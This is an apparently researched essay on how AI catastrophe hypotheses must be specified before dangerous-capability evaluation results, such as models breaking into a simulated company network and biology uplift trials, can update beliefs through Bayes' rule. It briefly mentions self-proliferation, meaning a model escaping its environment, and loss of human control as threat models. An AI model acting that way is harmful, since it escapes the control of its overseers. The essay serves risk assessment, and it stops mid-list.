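# How precisely AI catastrophe hypotheses must be specified for dangerous-capability evaluations to update them

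## Capability tests, threat models and Bayesian updating

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside laboratories run their own. A high score tends to make readers more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. How much more worried they should be depends on what they count as a catastrophe and how they think one would happen.

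On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a concrete example of the problem in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password in the company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test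 in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The test result may overstate or understate how good the models are at hacking. AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, no human team defended the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reported. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve it. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe 10% likely on 30 November and is deciding whether to revise that estimate on 2 December also needs to know whether this result was more likely in a future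 that ends in catastrophe than in one that does not.

High scores have so far done little to settle opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that expert opinion on the likelihood of humans losing control of AI "varies greatly". On biology, War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes one camp that expects AI to invent a virus capable of ending civilisation and another that expects it to add nothing to what the best human experts can do. Low scores would not settle the matter either, because current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

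### Kinds of evaluation

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) separated tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully, which they called alignment evaluations. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, persuasion and self-proliferation, the ability of a model to escape its local environment and keep itself running elsewhere. They also offered a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This rule is sensible as a precaution, but a credence in catastrophe also has to include the probability of that misuse or misalignment.

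Evaluators measure capabilities in three main ways. The cheapest is a question set, in which the model answers written questions, often multiple-choice, and the evaluators mark the answers. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Question sets mostly test knowledge, and they no longer distinguish between models once many score near the top.

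In an agent task, such as Zero Energy, the model receives a goal and some tools and works through the steps itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biology task in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design the checks on its own work. Passing such a task shows that a model can carry out a series of steps, at least in an environment that the evaluators built.

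Human uplift trials measure how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines the baseline as what they can achieve with the documents, search engines and ordinary software that anyone can already use. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. They attempted five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model a reverse genetics workflow, which biologists use to recover a virus from genetic material.

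In a study of 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing multistage work, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. But in another study the guide cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A reader told only that "AI helps novices with virology" cannot tell whether the evidence concerns writing a protocol or carrying one out.

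The laboratory trial is decent evidence about the mid-2025 models it tested, but weaker evidence about the models people use now. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the tested models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

### Threat models

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, including who or what acts, the steps involved, the capabilities used and the effect. It links an evaluation score to a harm. According to the CSIS guide, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Under the guide, evaluators should state the harmful outcome; the actor and the actor's existing resources; the bottleneck that the model removes; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability,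 concealment or required expertise; and the barriers that remain.

Zero Energy fits part of that description. It has a clear immediate outcome, control of a research network, but doesn't specify the actor. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and an intelligence service that already employs skilled hackers would benefit quite differently from a small criminal group. The range also omits the later steps, in which an intruder uses control of a network to cause large-scale harm. Readers can supply the actor and the later steps themselves, but doing so means building a threat model, and two readers who build different ones will reasonably draw different lessons from the same twelve successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

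### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule tells a person how to revise a credence on learning a result. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. These two probabilities are called likelihoods.

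Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A new model then passes a test. The person thinks a pass had a 0.8 probability if a catastrophe is coming and a 0.4 probability if it is not. The Bayes factor is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 9, and the new credence is 2/11, or about 18%.

If the model had failed, the same person would have used the complementary likelihoods, 0.2 and 0.6. The Bayes factor would have been one third, the odds 1 to 27, and the credence just under 4%. Anyone who would become more worried after a pass must become less worried after a failure, because the two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting credence. In this example, the person should expect a pass with probability 0.44 (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4), and the weighted average is the original 10%.

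Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the update, so a surprising result can be weak evidence. AISI did not expect any 2026 model to solve Zero Energy. Someone who gave a solution a probability of 0.05 whether or not a catastrophe is coming would be surprised by one, but should not change their credence in catastrophe. Someone who gave it 0.05 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.01 otherwise would have a Bayes factor of 5, which would raise a 10% credence in catastrophe to about 36%. A pass on a question set that every new model passes is also weak evidence, because its likelihood is close to 1 under both hypotheses.

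The second likelihood, the 0.4, causes most of the difficulty. "No AI catastrophe" covers futures in which models never become very capable, futures in which they do but defences hold, and futures in which nobody with access tries to do serious harm. A strong test result is quite likely in some of these futures, and the 0.4 is an average over all of them.

### Four levels of specificity

Hypotheses about AI catastrophe vary widely in detail. The table shows four levels of detail, using biology as the example. The figures in the last row are invented.

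| Level | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | AI causes a catastrophe this century. |
| Class of threat | People misuse AI to cause a biological catastrophe this century. |
| Pathway | This century, a small group without laboratory training uses a general-purpose model to plan and troubleshoot the production of a known virus, obtains the materials, makes the virus and releases it, with catastrophic results. |
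| Quantified scenario | From 2027 to 2031 such groups make two attempts a year, access to a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and one success in twenty kills more than a million people. |

The bare claim gives almost no guidance on which tests matter. Zero Energy and a virology question set both seem relevant, but a reader can't tell from the claim how probable either result would be if the claim were true. Naming the class of threat at least lets the reader set most of the cyber results aside. Specifying a pathway lets the reader link evidence to particular steps. The protocol-writing study bears on planning and the laboratory trial bears on production, but neither bears on obtaining materials.

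In the quantified scenario, ten attempts over five years, each with a 0.5% chance of success and a one-in-twenty chance of mass death if it succeeds, give about a 0.25% probability of the event, compared with 0.05% without the AI model. If an uplift trial led a reader to revise the 0.5%, the total would change in proportion. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents real models of this type for cyberattacks. The method starts from the risk without AI, estimates how each risk factor changes with measured capabilities, and combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes adding evaluation results to such a network as they arrive to update the risk estimate.

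Adding detail to a hypothesis cannot make it more probable. If the pathway is true, the class of threat and the bare claim are also true, so a person's credence in the pathway can never exceed their credence in either broader statement. A reader who studies one pathway closely and finds it improbable may have learned little about the bare claim, because other pathways could also make it true.

### What makes a catastrophe event well defined

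A hypothesis can describe the route to a catastrophe in detail and still leave the catastrophe vague. Before anyone can attach a likelihood to a hypothesis, it should define the catastrophe clearly enough for people to tell afterwards whether it happened. This requires specifying the outcome, the period and the deployment conditions.

The definition of catastrophe can change its estimated probability by orders of magnitude. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The mean estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% over five years. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths,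 produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point to the difference in definition, but the tournaments also had different participants, which may explain part of the gap.

Because that definition contains an "or", a wave of attacks on company networks might meet it by costing $100 billion without killing anyone, and Zero Energy is much better evidence about that event than about human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes even among the extreme outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. An argument that AI could cause severe disruption does not by itself establish any of them. The definition also needs a rule for attributing the outcome to AI. If the makers of a virus asked a chatbot for help once, and could have managed without it, people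 will disagree about whether AI caused the pandemic.

Surveys sometimes don't specify a time period. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A respondent thinking of the next decade and one thinking of the next five centuries could both answer 5% while holding very different beliefs. They should also react differently to a test of a current model, because it is much more relevant to the next few years than to the 2090s.

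Deployment conditions are who can use the models, with which safeguards, and what companies and governments do about the risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume pragmatic and cost-effective mitigations, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. They deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they concede that experts may have imagined different policies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, which adapted the 2023 question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced between the two surveys, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the added word.

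AISI obtained the Zero Energy result with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A reader whose hypothesis concerns attackers using the public versions can update on this result only with an estimate of how often attackers get past those safeguards.

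## How a broad hypothesis gets a likelihood

Even with the outcome, period and deployment conditions specified, "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many different futures. A small group might use a chatbot to make a virus, hackers might bring down power grids, or companies might hand too much control to mediocre software. A new model passing a hard virology test is roughly what one would expect in the virus futures, but it has little to do with the others.

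A test result can change someone's credence in a broad hypothesis that specifies no mechanism, because the result can be more or less probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. But a broad hypothesis has no likelihood until somebody has divided it into versions and decided how probable each version is.

### The weighted average

A hypothesis that covers several more specific ones is a composite hypothesis. Suppose that its versions H1, H2 and so on do not overlap and together cover all of H. The likelihood of a result E under H is then

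P(E|H) = P(E|H1) × P(H1|H) + P(E|H2) × P(H2|H) + …

The upright bar means "given". P(E|H1) is the probability of the result if the first version is true, and P(H1|H) is the weight of that version, which is its probability if H is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call these weights sub-priors. They point out that without sub-priors, a composite hypothesis has a set of likelihoods rather than a single one.

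Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 10% credence in an AI catastrophe, H, and divides that credence among three routes. Route A, a biological weapon that people made with AI help, gets 30% of it, route B, a cyberattack, gets 20%, and route C, everything else, gets 50%. A new model then passes the virology test. She thinks the probability of a pass was 0.9 if a catastrophe by route A is coming, because that route needs models with this sort of skill. She puts it at 0.5 for routes B and C, and at 0.45 if no catastrophe is coming.

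The likelihood of a pass under H is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62. The Bayes factor is 0.62 / 0.45, or about 1.38, which raises the odds of H from 1:9 to about 1.38:9.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of a pass | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: biological weapon | 3% | 0.9 | 5.8% |
| B: cyberattack | 2% | 0.5 | 2.1% |
| C: any other route | 5% | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| H: any AI catastrophe | 10% | 0.62 | 13.3% |
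| No AI catastrophe | 90% | 0.45 | 86.7% |

Her credence in route A nearly doubles, while her credence in catastrophe as a whole rises by only a third, because most of H consists of routes on which the test has little bearing.

The dilution depends on the weights. If she had put only 10% of the weight on A, the likelihood under H would have been 0.54 and she would have finished at 11.8%. With 60% on A, she would have finished at 15.4%. No choice of weights could have taken her below 11% or above 18.2%, because a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.9 must lie between them. Since both exceed 0.45, a pass should raise her probability for H whatever the weights. Someone who only wants to know the direction of the update therefore sometimes doesn't need to choose weights.

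But suppose she thinks route C consists mostly of accidents with mediocre systems, in futures where models stay fairly weak, and so lowers the chance of a pass under it from 0.5 to 0.3. With her original weights, a pass still raises the probability of H, to 11.4%. With weights of 10% on A, 20% on B and 70% on C, it lowers the probability to 9%. Two people could therefore agree about the chance of a pass under every route and still revise in opposite directions, only because they disagree about which route is most probable.

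### What "no catastrophe" predicts

The 0.45 in the example is also an average, over safe futures in which AI stays weak and safe futures in which it becomes strong but defences hold. If a pass has a probability of 0.1 in the weak-AI futures and 0.8 in the well-defended ones, and the person thinks the two kinds of future are equally probable, the average is 0.45.

If she thinks instead that 70% of the safe futures are safe because AI stays weak, the average falls to 0.31, the Bayes factor becomes 2, and a pass raises the probability of H from 10% to 18.2%. If she thinks that 80% of them are safe because defences hold, the average is 0.66. That is higher than the 0.62 under H, so a pass lowers the probability of H to about 9.4%. Her view of catastrophe is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because she changed her view of what makes the safe futures safe.

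With equal weights, the test mostly moves credence from one part of the denial to the other. The person's credence in "strong AI, good defences" rises from 45% to 77%, while "weak AI, no catastrophe" falls from 45% to just under 10%. H gains only 3.3 points. A pass on a capability test is mainly evidence that AI is capable, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the defences will work.

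People who write threat models rarely describe safe futures as carefully as catastrophic ones. They may write a page on how a group would make and release a virus, but only the word "otherwise" for the case in which nobody does.

### The catch-all problem

Route C in the example is "everything else", and its 0.5 is little better than a guess. The statisticians G. A. Barnard and L. J. Savage discussed this difficulty in an exchange published in 1962, which a statistics blog reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard said that probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities, but nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that one can add "something else" as a hypothesis, and that this works if something else is rather improbable. That condition fails badly here, since C has half of H's weight.

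Abner Shimony named this leftover hypothesis the catch-all in 1970, and other philosophers took up the name. In science it covers every theory that nobody has thought of yet. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the question of how probable a given piece of evidence is under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because answering it would require predicting the future course of science. He contrasted this with cases where likelihoods are easy, such as the phases of Venus that Galileo saw, which were certain under Copernicus's theory and impossible under Ptolemy's.

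Questions about AI catastrophe have a slight advantage over scientific theories here. If catastrophe is clearly defined, it either happens or it doesn't, so H and its denial cover every possibility. But H still includes routes to catastrophe that nobody has described, and its denial still includes reasons for safety that nobody has foreseen.

A possibility that wasn't considered can overturn a result that looked decisive. Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector checking whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the restaurant takes them and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of that is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, for a careless one, which makes the result more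 than three million times as likely if the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she gives this idea the same prior probability as each of the other two, she should be over 99.9% confident that the strips are contaminated, and her credence in a careless kitchen should fall from almost 100% to about 0.03%.

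The ratio between "careless" and "careful" is still more than three million to one, but it no longer matters very much. Both of the inspector's hypotheses had made the result very improbable, and that should have warned her. An evaluator in her position might discover that the model's training data had included the answers to the virology test.

John Earman, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1992 that new theories should be "shaven off" from the catch-all, so that a new theory takes some of the catch-all's probability and the theories already on the list keep theirs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, when doctors discover a new disease, the hypothesis that it caused a patient's symptoms comes out of the catch-all for causes not yet on the list. Similarly, if someone thinks of a new route to AI catastrophe tomorrow, its credence should normally come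 out of the 5% on route C. A person who instead adds each new scenario's credence to the old total will become more and more worried just by making a longer list.

Earman himself objected that shaving off gives later theories smaller and smaller probabilities and describes scientific revolutions poorly. Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the idea without these problems by refusing, as Shimony had, to put a number on the catch-all. In one version of their method, the catch-all's prior and likelihood are symbols without values. The credence in each listed hypothesis then contains an unknown too, so nobody can compute it, but the unknowns cancel in the ratio of any two of these credences.

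### Comparing only specific hypotheses

Salmon's remedy relied on the same cancellation. He argued that if nobody can determine the likelihood under the catch-all, people should compare a theory with a definite rival instead of evaluating it in isolation. In the example, the person's odds on route A against route B were 3 to 2 before the test. A pass is 1.8 times as probable under A as under B, so it raises the odds to 2.7 to 1, whatever the right numbers are for route C and the safe futures.

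A family of views called likelihoodism turns the remedy into a general principle. It starts from the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. The law, as worded in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), is that data support one hypothesis more than another if they are more probable under the first. Many adherents also use the ratio of the two probabilities to measure the strength of the support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* lists Anthony Edwards, Richard Royall and Elliott Sober among the prominent likelihoodists. They think scientists should report only these ratios and leave each reader to combine them with a prior.

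Likelihoodists accept a likelihood only if it is objective, meaning that the hypothesis entails either the data or an exact chance of the data. "This coin lands heads with a chance of exactly 0.65" meets this requirement, and statisticians call it a simple hypothesis. "The chance is greater than 0.65" fails because it covers many exact chances, and somebody would have to choose how to weight them.

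In a hypothetical uplift trial, ten novices try a laboratory task with a model's help and three succeed. This result is about 4.6 times as probable if the model gives each novice a 30% chance of success as it is if the chance is 10%, the same as without the model. But the claim that the chance is "more than 10%" also covers 80%, and the result is about seventy times less probable under 80% than under 10%. "The model helps" therefore has no likelihood ratio against "the model does not help" until someone specifies how large they expect the help to be.

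*A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) proposes extending the law to broader hypotheses because statisticians so often need them. Under the strict version, hardly any claim about AI catastrophe would qualify. Even route A doesn't entail an exact chance that a given model passes a given test, and the 0.9 was one person's judgement. The narrow claims inside a quantified scenario, such as the rate at which novices finish a task, would qualify, and evaluators can measure those.

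Likelihoodism is therefore a good rule for reporting trials but a poor one for deciding how worried to be. The food inspector's ratio of three million to one was correct, but closing the restaurant because of it would have been a mistake. In *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, Gandenberger (2014) argues that no rule based on likelihoods alone can adequately guide which hypotheses we commit to.

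Choosing the rival hypothesis after seeing the data is also a problem. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* objects that anyone looking for a good fit can easily find a hypothesis that makes the data more probable than the hypothesis under test does. After a model passes a test, someone can write a catastrophe story in which that pass was certain, and the law of likelihood will rank the story above every hypothesis on which the pass was less than certain. Bayesians can answer that such a story has a tiny prior. Likelihoodists can't give that answer in their reports, because they keep priors out of them. By 1972, Hacking himself had come to doubt that the likelihood ratio objectively measures anything.

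### Sober on testability

Sober's account of testing, in his 1999 paper *Testability*, starts from the idea that people always test a hypothesis against a rival. Usually, neither hypothesis gives an observation a probability without further claims, called auxiliary assumptions. An observation can test one hypothesis against the other if, with the auxiliaries added, its probability differs between them. People must also already have good reason to believe the auxiliaries, and that reason must not depend on assuming either hypothesis or on having made the observation.

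Sober used this against the argument that living things must have an intelligent designer. Someone who claims that a designer would have given animals the eyes they have is assuming a good deal about what the designer wanted and could do. Usually he has inferred those aims from the eyes themselves. Anyone can make a hypothesis predict any observation with certainty this way, so the observation doesn't test the hypothesis.

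Route A also needs auxiliaries. To get from "a group will make a biological weapon with AI help" to a 0.9 probability that this model passes the virology test, evaluators have to assume that models able to help such a group generally do well on tests like this, and that the group would use a model about as good as this one. They can look for independent evidence of the first assumption without first deciding whether a catastrophe is coming, for example by checking whether models with higher scores also give novices better advice in a laboratory. Sober's condition rules out seeing that the model passed and then deciding that the dangerous models are the ones that pass. Critics who call predictions of AI doom unfalsifiable often have auxiliaries of that kind in mind.

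Sober's standard may be too easy to meet. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, argues that its restrictions on auxiliary assumptions are partly redundant, partly unjustified, and so weak that almost all theories count as testable. He also finds that the standard has the odd consequence that if one group of people is justified in believing a claim, every group is. If Lutz is right, a broad catastrophe hypothesis could meet the standard and still have a Bayes factor so close to 1 that the result hardly matters, because the standard doesn't require the probability of the result to differ much between the rival hypotheses.

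### Reasoning inside a hypothesis

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* (2024), an essay by Max H on the rationalist forum LessWrong, is partly a response to complaints that some people had failed to update on recent progress in AI. As he describes the common story, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed detailed theories of how smarter-than-human AI would go wrong, language models then turned out differently from what those theories implied, and so any good Bayesian should have become less convinced of the theories.

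Max H argues that to judge how likely an observation is under each hypothesis, people must first be able to "mentally inhabit" a world in which that hypothesis is simply true. They need to understand how that world works in enough detail to infer what else would happen there and how surprising a new observation would be. He thinks this is probably harder than stating another person's view well enough to pass as someone who holds it. It is easy in textbook problems because a world in which a patient has a disease or a coin is bent looks almost exactly like ours, but a world shortly before an AI catastrophe may differ more.

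He also asks for at least one concrete hypothesis, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence so far. A detective needs some idea of how anyone could have committed the murder before it makes sense to ask how well the clues fit a particular suspect. "I don't know" can serve as the rival to a single good theory, but it can't replace that theory.

Probability theory doesn't require a hypothesis to be specific before it can have a likelihood. Under the axioms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, the probability of any statement given any other is always defined. A coherent agent therefore always has some probability that a model would pass a virology evaluation given catastrophe, even if she can't explain that probability and nobody else shares it. She can validly use it in Bayes' rule to calculate an answer.

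This is correct, and it shows that updating on a vague hypothesis is possible. But a single overall likelihood for a broad hypothesis often isn't enough for the next update. Suppose the model also passes a second virology test. Someone who has only the two overall likelihoods, 0.62 and 0.45, multiplies her odds by 1.38 again and reaches a credence in catastrophe of 17.4%. Someone else has the full breakdown, with routes A, B and C under H, and weak-AI and well-defended futures under its denial. Suppose the probability of passing the second test is the same as for the first in each of these five cases, and the two results are independent within each case. The probability of two passes is then 0.418 under H and 0.325 under its denial. The Bayes factor for both passes together is about 1.29, which gives a credence in catastrophe of 12.5%.

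The two people agreed on 13.3% after the first pass, but the second pass raised one person's probability of catastrophe and slightly lowered the other's. The first pass had already made the weak-AI futures improbable, so the main rival to catastrophe was now a future with strong AI and good defences, where a pass has a probability of 0.8. A pass is less likely than that under H if over half of H lies in routes where the test has a 0.5 chance of being passed. Someone who had not divided up the hypotheses could not have predicted that the second pass would move the two people in opposite directions.

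Max H sets a related requirement, that people multiply Bayes factors only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. He imagines someone whose theory of AI didn't allow for how well human feedback would work in shaping a language model's behaviour, so that GPT-4 surprised her. She should lower her credence in the theory once, but not again for every new paper on steering language models, because once human feedback has worked, the later successes are no longer very surprising. The same applies when a model passes several similar biology tests. Double-counting evidence is easier with a broad hypothesis, because results that are independent under each version of it usually aren't independent under the hypothesis as a whole.

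A commenter on the essay added that even a fairly specific hypothesis leaves some quantities open, so its likelihood depends on what a person believes about them. In his made-up example, the three hypotheses are that American intelligence agencies are leaving AI development alone, speeding it up or slowing it down. Progress turns out to be fast at OpenAI and slow at Meta. This is evidence that the agencies are meddling if companies seldom differ that much without interference, but very weak evidence if such differences are common anyway. The hypotheses don't specify how common they are, so the person's conclusion depends on her own assumptions about ordinary variation, perhaps without her noticing.

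Max H's requirements therefore work better as a check on the quality of an update than as a condition for updating at all. A person who can't explain why a pass would be more probable before a catastrophe than before a safe outcome still has a likelihood ratio, but she can't tell whether it reflects anything beyond her mood. It is a separate problem how she should proceed if she can only narrow the numbers to a range.

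### The cost of precision

Dividing H into A, B and C helps a lot, and it doesn't lower the prior as long as the person keeps all three, because the three credences still add up to 10%. Replacing H with only one detailed version can lower the prior, since added detail can never raise it.

Adding detail lowers a hypothesis's prior, but it may make the evidence probable enough to make up for that. Salmon's example is stellar parallax, the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars that an observer on a moving Earth should see. Nobody in Galileo's time could see it, which counted against Copernicus. His supporters could add the assumption that the stars are enormously far away, so that the theory predicted no visible shift and the likelihood rose to 1. But the hypothesis now included both Copernicus's theory and the distance of the stars, and people at the time thought the combination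 improbable. That low prior was reasonable, even though the stars turned out to be that distant and the detailed hypothesis was true.

The virology test shows the limit of this trade. The person's credence in route A was 3%, and the probability of a pass under route A was 0.9. Suppose she now adds to route A the detail that this particular model passes this particular test. The likelihood rises to 1, and the prior falls to 3% × 0.9, or 2.7%. After the pass, her credence in the detailed version is 5.8%, the same as in plain route A, so including the result in the hypothesis gains her nothing.

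Salmon shows that when two theories each come with a scenario that makes the evidence certain, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. His example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which some scientists attributed to an asteroid or comet and others to volcanoes, each with a scenario they found plausible. He suggests looking for a new observation that is certain under one scenario and impossible under the other. Few AI evaluations will come close to that, but a detailed hypothesis at least makes it easier to see which evaluation would help.

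Suppose the person splits her 3% credence in route A into 1% for untrained groups and 2% for trained teams. A new laboratory trial then finds that novices with a model's help can now recover a virus. She gives this finding a probability of 0.7 if an untrained group is going to cause the catastrophe, 0.3 if a trained team is, and 0.2 in every other case. The most precise hypothesis gains the most proportionally, though it remains the least probable of the three. Her credence in the untrained-group route more than triples, from 1% to 3.4%, while her credence in route A as a whole roughly doubles, from 3% to 6.3%, and her credence in any AI catastrophe rises from 10% to 13%.

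## Updating when likelihoods are only partly known

The person who updated on the virology test gave its result a likelihood of 0.62 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.45 if it isn't. She could not defend either number to two decimal places, but often she doesn't need to. The direction of the update depends only on which likelihood is larger, and rough ranges for the two are enough to put bounds on its size. She needs exact values only if she wants an exact new credence.

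### Order, ranges and exact values

If an evaluator is sure only that a model is more likely to pass a test when a catastrophe is coming than when one isn't, a pass should make her more worried, but she can't tell whether by a tenth of a percentage point or by thirty points. If the model passes one test and fails another, knowing only this about each test isn't enough for her to work out which result outweighs the other.

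Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts with a 5% credence in H. She thinks the probability of a pass is between 0.6 and 0.9 if H is true and between 0.2 and 0.5 if it is false. The Bayes factor for a pass is therefore between 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. A pass raises her credence to between 5.9% and 19.1%, and a failure would have lowered it to between 0.7% and 4.0%.

Now suppose she is less sure about the safe futures and widens the second range to 0.2–0.7. The smallest Bayes factor falls to 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, and her credence after a pass could be anywhere from 4.3% to 19.1%. She no longer knows whether a pass should make her more or less worried, although her view of the catastrophic futures hasn't changed.

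The direction of the update can be clear even when the ranges overlap, because the same unknown may affect both likelihoods. Perhaps she is unsure only about how hard the test is. If it is easy, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.7, and if it is hard, they are 0.6 and 0.2. For difficulties in between, both likelihoods shift by the same fraction of their range. The Bayes factor then lies between 1.29 and 3, so a pass should worry her after all. The 0.86 came from pairing the hard-test value for H with the easy-test value for its denial, and no single test could have both.

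| What she knows about a pass | Bayes factor | Credence after a pass, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| More probable under H | Above 1 | Above 5% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 under H, 0.2 to 0.5 otherwise | 1.2 to 4.5 | 5.9% to 19.1% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 under H, 0.2 to 0.7 otherwise | 0.86 to 4.5 | 4.3% to 19.1% |
| The same ranges, but both depend on the test's difficulty | 1.29 to 3 | 6.3% to 13.6% |
| 0.8 under H, 0.4 otherwise | 2 | 9.5% |

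Ranges get wider as results accumulate. With the original ranges, two passes that are independent given each hypothesis have a combined Bayes factor between 1.44 and 20.25, which raises her probability from 5% to somewhere between 7.0% and 51.6%. She is now more certain that she should raise her estimate, but less sure how far to raise it. A vague prior widens the range further. If she had started with a range of 2% to 10%, a single pass would have left her between 2.4% and 33.3%.

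### The most that a p-value can show

For some trials, statistical theory can limit the Bayes factor without anyone guessing at likelihoods. Uplift trials often report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model made no difference (the null hypothesis). The alternative hypothesis is that the model helps. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) avoid specifying how much it helps by finding the largest Bayes factor that any of a wide class of alternatives could produce.

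Their formula gives the smallest possible Bayes factor for the null against the alternative:

smallest Bayes factor for the null = −e × p × ln p

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For a p-value of 0.05, the formula gives 0.407, so the evidence multiplies the odds against the null by at most 1 / 0.407, or about 2.5. For a p-value of 0.01, the limit is about 8. Many readers would expect a p-value of 0.05 to mean odds of 19 to 1 against the null.

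If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues represent this with the curves ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ puts more of the p-values near zero. The height of the curve at the observed p-value is the Bayes factor against the null. This height is greatest when ξ = 1 / ln(1/p), where it equals 1 / (e × p × ln(1/p)), the reciprocal of the formula above.

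The limit is low because p-values near 0.05 are also fairly uncommon when the alternative hypothesis is true. If a model helps a lot, the p-value would usually be much smaller. Sellke and colleagues imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. With standard tests, at least 23% of the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05 will be ones that do nothing, and typically the share is nearer to half.

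The bound has several conditions:

- The p-value is below 1/e, or about 0.37.
- The null is precise, such as "no difference", and really does make all p-values equally probable.
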